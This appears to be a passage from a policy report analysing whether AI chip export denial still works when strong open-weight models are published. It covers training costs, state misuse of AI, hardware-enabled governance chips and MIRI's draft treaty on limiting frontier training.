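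Money would not be the main obstacle. A training run the size of V4-Pro's would take ten thousand H200s about six weeks. That is 10 million chip-hours, or $20 million at $2 an hour. Staff, data and failed experiments would make the total several times higher, but it might still be comparable to what donors gave for the uranium.

Finding someone to make the promise would be harder. Washington can't commit Alibaba to publishing anything, and Beijing has just proposed giving itself more say over what Alibaba publishes. Beijing could still promise in the final catalogue that new general-purpose models will need no licence. The US Treasury could issue a general licence allowing American sites to offer published weights to civilians in Iran and Cuba. That would cost nothing and would at least show that the United States means to leave ordinary uses alone.

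## The argument that open weights undermine the case for denial

Critics and defenders of chip denial can both cite downloads of open-weight models as evidence. Critics can argue that if Russia and Iran can run models only a few months behind the world's best, suppliers may be giving up sales and goodwill for almost nothing. They can add that downloaded models already help armies and police, that a state can use its permitted chips to improve them, and that customers turned away by American companies will buy from China.

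### A delay of a few months

In 2026, open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. An excluded state that waits that long gets for free roughly the capability that suppliers were trying to withhold.

Outside China, chip denial doesn't cause most of the delay. Cuba couldn't afford to train a frontier model even if Nvidia would sell it any chip, so its best model would still be one built elsewhere. Russia could train larger models if it had more chips, but Sberbank has already trained GigaChat from scratch, and a Russian office will often get better results from a recent Qwen model.

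In China, more chips would almost certainly mean better models. The effect of the controls there depends on how far behind the Americans Chinese developers would be without them, which nobody can observe. The controls account for the whole gap if Chinese developers would otherwise have caught up, but only for the part beyond three months if they would have been three months behind anyway.

The gap between Chinese and American models also changes too quickly for a government to plan around. In July, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought K3 could narrow the gap within "weeks". By November, the warning was that Chinese models could fall nine months behind.

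Defenders of denial can answer that a few months may matter a great deal. In the earlier illustration, a six-month lag left the company in Minsk needing 1.4 times its rival's hours. If progress sped up so that better models halved the hours every three months, the company would need four times its rival's hours.

A delay also gives people time to protect themselves. Suppose a new closed model finds 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and developers fix half of the remaining flaws every two months. Attackers who get an equally good model six months later will find 125 flaws still open, instead of all 1,000. The delay only helps if developers use the time and their customers install the fixes.

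A state that downloads a model is still limited by how many chips it has. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot, which had K3's weights before anyone else, stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling the model because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity.

The 7,500 H20s in the earlier estimate for a country of 90 million could run about 45,000 agents at once if they did nothing else. A rival with a million H20s could run about six million. The rival would have a huge advantage in research that can be divided among many agents, but hardly any in a single break-in. The critics therefore have a good case about the quality of the models that Cubans and Iranians can run, but a much weaker one about China and about anything that takes a lot of computation.

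### Armies, censors and hackers

A government can use the same chips to tutor pupils and to monitor their parents' messages. If 90 million people each send 50 messages a day, with 40 tokens in each, that makes 180 billion tokens a day. One H20 can process about 178 million input tokens a day at the speed Ant Group measured, so roughly 1,000 of them could process every message. A small model would need far fewer. Since the basic question-and-answer service takes 6,800 H20s, a government with enough chips for its schools would have more than enough to monitor all these messages.

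Armies can use published weights too. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted Meta's Llama 2 13B into a military question-answering model called ChatBIT. A model of that size takes up 6.5 GB at 4 bits per weight and runs on a gaming graphics card.

Iran provides more recent evidence. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) covers January to June, when the Iranian government crushed mass protests and then fought the United States and Israel. The security company's analysts concluded that AI very likely sped up what Iranian hackers, propagandists and police already did, without giving them new abilities. Their examples include:

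- Hackers whom Google tracks as APT42 used its Gemini model to write and debug malicious tools, and to invent characters who could win a target's trust.
- A group calling itself Ababil of Minab reportedly used ChatGPT to refine a script for deleting databases, which it used in April against Vyncs, an American vehicle-tracking service.
- A network of fake accounts known as Storm-2035 had earlier used ChatGPT to write posts in several languages.

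The study names only two language models used in Iranian operations, ChatGPT and Gemini, both hosted American services. Denying Iran chips did not prevent these uses, because the models ran on the companies' own servers. OpenAI and Google could stop them only by finding and closing the accounts.

In several other cases, investigators inferred that hackers had used AI but couldn't tell which model. One clue was that a malicious program's debugging messages contained emojis, which human programmers rarely put there. Another security firm, HarfangLab, found traces of AI in a January campaign against human rights activists, but judged that the AI had not made up for the hackers' poor technical understanding.

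Iranian hackers may be using open-weight models without anyone reporting it. OpenAI and Google can search their customers' requests for abuse and publish what they find, but nobody can do that for a copy of Qwen on a laptop in Tehran. If the American companies got better at closing accounts, the hackers would presumably switch to downloaded models.

Defenders of denial can reply that controls on training hardware were not designed to stop uses like these. Much of what worries people about Iran needs neither a frontier model nor a large cluster. Leaked records suggest that Iranian security agencies have used FindFace, a Russian facial recognition system, since 2019. An Iranian-designed drone that Ukraine shot down in June 2025 carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer module made for robots and cameras. Recorded Future found no public evidence that Iran itself used that version of the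 drone in 2026.

This reply is fair, but it means that denial has a smaller security benefit. Officials who give it can't also count phishing, censorship and drones among the harms that denial prevents. They can claim only that denial stops a government from training models more capable than any it could download. BIS has not limited itself to that goal, since its November rule on remote access covers inference as well as training.

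A broader denial could also hamper the censors. But if suppliers kept a country of 90 million below 1,000 H20s to do this, its schools and offices would have less than a sixth of the chips they needed for a basic service, and the government might let the censors use those first.

### Pooling permitted chips

A state could also pool the chips it got for schools and hospitals and use them to train a model. The 7,500 H20s would need almost a year for a training run the size of DeepSeek V4-Pro's and about 48 years for one the size of Grok 4's, and they would be unavailable to users throughout. Chips left in separate hospitals would take even longer because they lack the fast links that training requires.

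Improving an existing model is much quicker. The same chips could perform 10²³ operations in three and a half days, enough to train V4-Pro on another 340 billion tokens, or 1% of the text DeepSeek used. A government could make the model noticeably better at Persian, programming or some military task. This training would still fall far short of frontier training, because American developers also adapt their models, starting from stronger ones and using far more computation.

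That reply gets weaker with time if the denying state fears a particular ability rather than just a rival's lead. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two thirds every year. At that rate it would fall 27-fold in three years, and the 7,500 H20s could then train a model as good as Grok 4 in under two years. More capable models would exist by then, but anything dangerous that Grok 4 could do would be just as dangerous. A supplier who wanted to keep that ability out of reach would have to cut the permitted number of chips by two thirds every year, and the cuts would soon affect hospitals.

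### A push towards Chinese suppliers

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative drives people to smugglers, unmonitored machines and providers outside Western regulation. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s in eight months before American prosecutors broke it up in 2025. At $35,000 each, that is about 4,600 chips, more than enough for a basic AI service in a country the size of Cuba.

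Smuggling shows that restrictions can be evaded, but whether they push countries towards China is a separate question, with different answers for models and chips. Chinese models are popular even where access to other models is unrestricted. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source*, reports concern in Washington about their growing use overseas, and many American companies have chosen them for their price. Russian companies use Qwen heavily, but they might well have chosen it without any controls, so their use of it is poor evidence that controls push countries towards China.

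Iran had also turned to China and Russia for surveillance technology before the first AI chip controls of October 2022, so those controls can't have contributed to that decision, though older sanctions may have.

The argument is stronger for chips. Sberbank built its data centres mainly on Western hardware and began looking to China when it could no longer buy more. Every Russian order would give Huawei money and customers who learn to use its software and may not return to Nvidia if the controls end. Huawei can't yet make enough chips for China, so it gains little from the extra demand now, but it will gain more as its production grows.

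### Who would restrict the most capable weights

If published weights undermine denial, a government could try to restrict their publication as well. Few prominent people in the debate want a complete ban. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Anthropic as the most prominent company not to sign the July letter defending open weights. Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its own closed models.

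Amodei denied this in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, which he published on 27 July. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and said that stopping American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would do nothing about his two main fears.

His greater fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress people. He argues that this danger doesn't depend on whether the government publishes the models, because the most dangerous one may be trained in secret and given only to the Chinese army and security services. He also fears that criminals or terrorists will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Open weights may increase that risk, since nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them.

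Amodei wants governments to do three things:

- withhold powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and stop smuggling;
- deter large-scale distillation, which he says can bring Chinese models "within a few months" of American ones;
- require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

Open weights don't make denial pointless if its purpose is to stop Beijing from overtaking the United States in secret, because a published model that trails by six months doesn't defeat that purpose. This argument applies to China, but it gives no reason to refuse a few hundred chips to Cuba, which is not going to overtake the United States.

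Mandatory testing could still restrict the most capable open weights, because testing achieves little unless developers withhold the models that fail. Özcan and colleagues go further and would require developers to provide credible evidence that the risks can be mitigated before publishing a model.

Microsoft and the letter's other signatories reject prohibition and argue that wide access helps people build safeguards. Amodei doubts this. He thinks that in biology, an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccine campaign takes years even when it goes well. The letter's claim is more convincing for software, where a program's owner can find and fix flaws with the same model an attacker would use.

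The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, opposes any testing agency. Fortune (2026) quotes him calling it "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. He argues that models would wait in line for approval and that the United States would fall behind, because China would not accept the same constraints.

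China may be less permissive than Sacks assumes. *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs* (Yang, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was considering tighter export controls on AI, and the draft catalogue followed in October. But these are restrictions on exports, and would not slow a Chinese company selling at home the way Sacks fears for American companies.

OpenAI signed the letter, but its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", according to Krywko.

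### Controls inside the chip

Gomes thinks governments should stop trying to control model weights and build safeguards into the hardware instead. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption and failed, because anyone could copy the code. Published weights are just as easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that come from very few factories.

The main design that Gomes discusses is called FlexHEG, short for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees. Manufacturers would seal an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure along with a second processor that checks how the owner is using it. The second processor could confirm that a training run had stayed below a limit without revealing the model or the data. Gomes proposes starting with three rules:

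1. The chip keeps a signed record of every training run above a set size.
2. A frontier model runs only on approved machines, so that nobody can make unauthorised copies.
3. The chip reports to a licensing authority at regular intervals. If it misses a report, its abilities shrink, but it doesn't shut down immediately.

A chip like this could make narrow denial much easier. A hospital in Havana could buy hardware that runs any published model but can't be used in a large training run, and the supplier wouldn't need to count the chips as carefully. Gomes says the chip could check its licence offline and renew it only occasionally, which would suit a hospital with an unreliable connection.

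The rule on frontier models is hard to reconcile with open publication. Anyone who downloads K3 has a copy that will run on any H20 already in service. Gomes admits that older chips would stay outside the system for years, and compares them to the old equipment that remained in use while governments phased out ozone-destroying chemicals. The comparison is reasonable for countries that keep buying new chips, but an excluded state that relies on old chips would be the last to replace them.

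The regular reports would also remove the main advantage of downloaded weights, which is that no one abroad can withdraw them. If Washington could let a hospital's licence lapse, running a model domestically would be little safer than having an account with OpenAI. Gomes takes this seriously and cites a warning that even allies might refuse chips with a remote off-switch. The proposed remedy is to require several governments to approve any restriction. Independent auditors would examine the logs, and the rules would expire unless governments renewed them. Iran might accept such a chip if China had to approve any cut-off, but it would have less reason to if only Western governments did.

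The same facts can support the bleaker conclusion that trying to control what AI can do is futile. Adapting a published model costs little, nobody can recall it, and American free-speech law may rule out a ban on publishing it. On this view, governments should make developers disclose what they build and pay for foreseeable harm, strengthen their own defences, and accept that chip exports give them some leverage but not control. Gomes is more hopeful because the proposed chips would allow supervision of use as well as supply. No manufacturer yet sells such chips in quantity, so the bleaker view is more realistic for the next few years.

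### When denial can be both narrow and useful

None of these writers puts it this way, but the argument that denial is narrow and the argument that it is useless meet in one condition:

level needed for ordinary uses ≤ best published model < level the denying state wants to withhold

Denial is narrow only if published models are good enough for what ordinary people need. If those models also reach the level that the denying state wants to withhold, denial protects only an advantage in scale. Published models must therefore fall between these two levels for denial to be narrow and still withhold that capability, but this isn't sufficient. Excluded states also need chips to run the models, and five of the six can't lawfully buy them from American suppliers.

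In April 2026, GLM-5.1 scored 150 on Epoch's index, and closed models were about 8 points ahead, at 158. GPT-5.5 also scored about 8 points higher than GPT-5 and came out a little over eight months later, so the frontier rises by roughly one point a month. At that pace, it would reach about 182 in April 2028.

Ordinary users fall into two kinds. A clinic needs a model as good as the version of GPT-4o that helped clinicians in Nairobi, which scored 129. A software exporter has to stay within, say, 10 points of the frontier to keep its clients, which would mean scoring 172 in April 2028.

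The denying state might also want to keep the excluded state from gaining a particular ability it fears, such as designing a pathogen, that appears at some fixed score, here 170. Or it might want to keep the excluded state at least 5 points behind the frontier, which would put the line at 177. Both lines and the exporter's margin are invented for illustration.

| How developers publish | Best published score, April 2028 | Enough for the clinic (129)? | Enough for the exporter (172)? | Below the fixed line (170)? | Below the moving line (177)? |
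|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As today, 8 points behind | 174 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| At once | 182 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nothing new after April 2026 | 150 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| After 18 months | 164 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

In April 2026 the condition held on all of these measures. A score of 150 was enough for both the clinic and the exporter, and it was below both lines. The condition held comfortably for the clinic but only just for the exporter, who needed 148 when the moving line was at 153. If developers keep publishing as they do now, the condition will continue to hold for a state that only wants a lead. If the state instead fears a fixed ability, published models will reach that ability around December 2027, eight months after closed models do.

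For China, the condition has to use the best model Chinese companies have built, rather than the best published model, because the Chinese army can use even the models those companies never release.

If developers published frontier weights immediately, denying chips would do almost nothing to limit which models people could use. It would still limit the scale at which they could run them. K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1,400 GB at 4 bits, so the weights alone would fill the memory of fifteen H20s. This would restrict schools more than intelligence agencies, which can obtain that many chips more easily.

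If the publication of open weights stopped, denying chips would become more useful to suppliers every month, as the frontier moved further from the last published model. The exporter would suffer long before the clinic did. If Beijing had stopped publication for its own reasons, defenders of American policy could call the exporter's loss an unfortunate accident. But if Washington had pressed for it, they could no longer describe the denial as narrow.

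Developers could release models in tiers or after a delay. A fixed delay would keep published models a steady distance behind the frontier, but it would only postpone the date they reach a given capability level. With an 18-month delay, they would reach 170 in October 2028 instead of December 2027. Those ten months would help if people used them to prepare a defence.

Tiers like the ones Chinese scholars have proposed could limit the capability of openly available models for longer, because developers would never publish models above a set level. The tiers would have to be based on what models can do, and every leading developer would have to comply, since a single developer that published a more capable model would make it available to everyone. Amodei accepts that testing has to be global for this reason, and thinks Beijing might agree at least on biological weapons.

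No way of publishing can both satisfy the exporter and respect the fixed line in April 2028, because the exporter needs 172 and the line is at 170. The conflict doesn't depend on these exact numbers, because the exporter wants a model that is excellent at programming, and such a model will also be good at breaking into other people's software. A nurse's needs don't conflict with security in this way. Denial can probably stay both narrow and useful for clinics, schools and routine office work, but not for the most demanding programming.

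### A treaty that would freeze the frontier

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would change the condition by stopping the frontier itself. MIRI is an American non-profit organisation whose researchers believe that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would probably destroy humanity if developers built it with today's methods. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that enforces these limits:

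- **Training.** Nobody may use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a new model, and inspectors must approve any run above 10²².
- **Adapting.** Nobody may use more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further.
- **Chips.** Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, or more than their combined 1,280 GB of memory, must be in a building that inspectors can visit.

Training V4-Pro took ten times the permitted computation, so nobody could train another model like it. People could keep using the copies they have. Scher and colleagues say that stopping them would not be feasible, but that governments could prevent large modifications. The ministry in the earlier example, which adapted V4-Pro with a billion tokens of text in its own language, could use 34 times as much text before it needed approval.

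MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the thresholds should prevent the training of superintelligence while exempting most household and personal use. They would also exempt many hospitals. The memory limit matters most for chips suited to inference. Fourteen H20s would exceed it, but it would take 107 to exceed the limit on computing power. A hospital with 13 H20s could run V4-Pro, which needs about 800 GB at 4 bits, without telling any inspector. To run K3, it would have to use a monitored building.

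A national service could also stay mostly unmonitored. The 6,800 H20s for a country of 90 million would fit into about 520 separate clusters, which don't need to be connected for inference. The draft forbids states from scattering chips to evade inspection, but a hospital that keeps a small cluster for its own patients wouldn't be breaking that rule.

States outside the treaty would do worse. Article I allows only members to own chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and the coalition would use export controls against everyone else. Thirteen H20s couldn't produce a superintelligence on their own, so the wording leaves room to exempt a hospital in a non-member state, though export officers might interpret it more strictly. An excluded government could at least end its exclusion by joining and accepting inspections, an option Cuba doesn't have under the present embargo.

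The joint condition would hold more securely under this treaty than under any of the four ways of publishing. The denying states want to withhold superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. That is far beyond what any clinic needs. Since nobody could train a better model, the exporter in Minsk would stop falling further behind its rival in Warsaw. It would also get no improved models, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement gives up beneficial AI capabilities.

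It would remain secure only if training methods also stopped improving. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling to a third of the previous year's level, a permitted training run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that matches V4-Pro after about two years. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, although such research would be harder to inspect than a building full of chips.

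Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that their proposed treaty would probably work if governments adopted it at once, but developers have since published much stronger models. Scher and colleagues say that governments would need to control inference as well as training if a model could cause a catastrophe just by running. Nobody could recall such a model once a developer had published it, so inspectors would then have to watch the hospital's thirteen H20s too.
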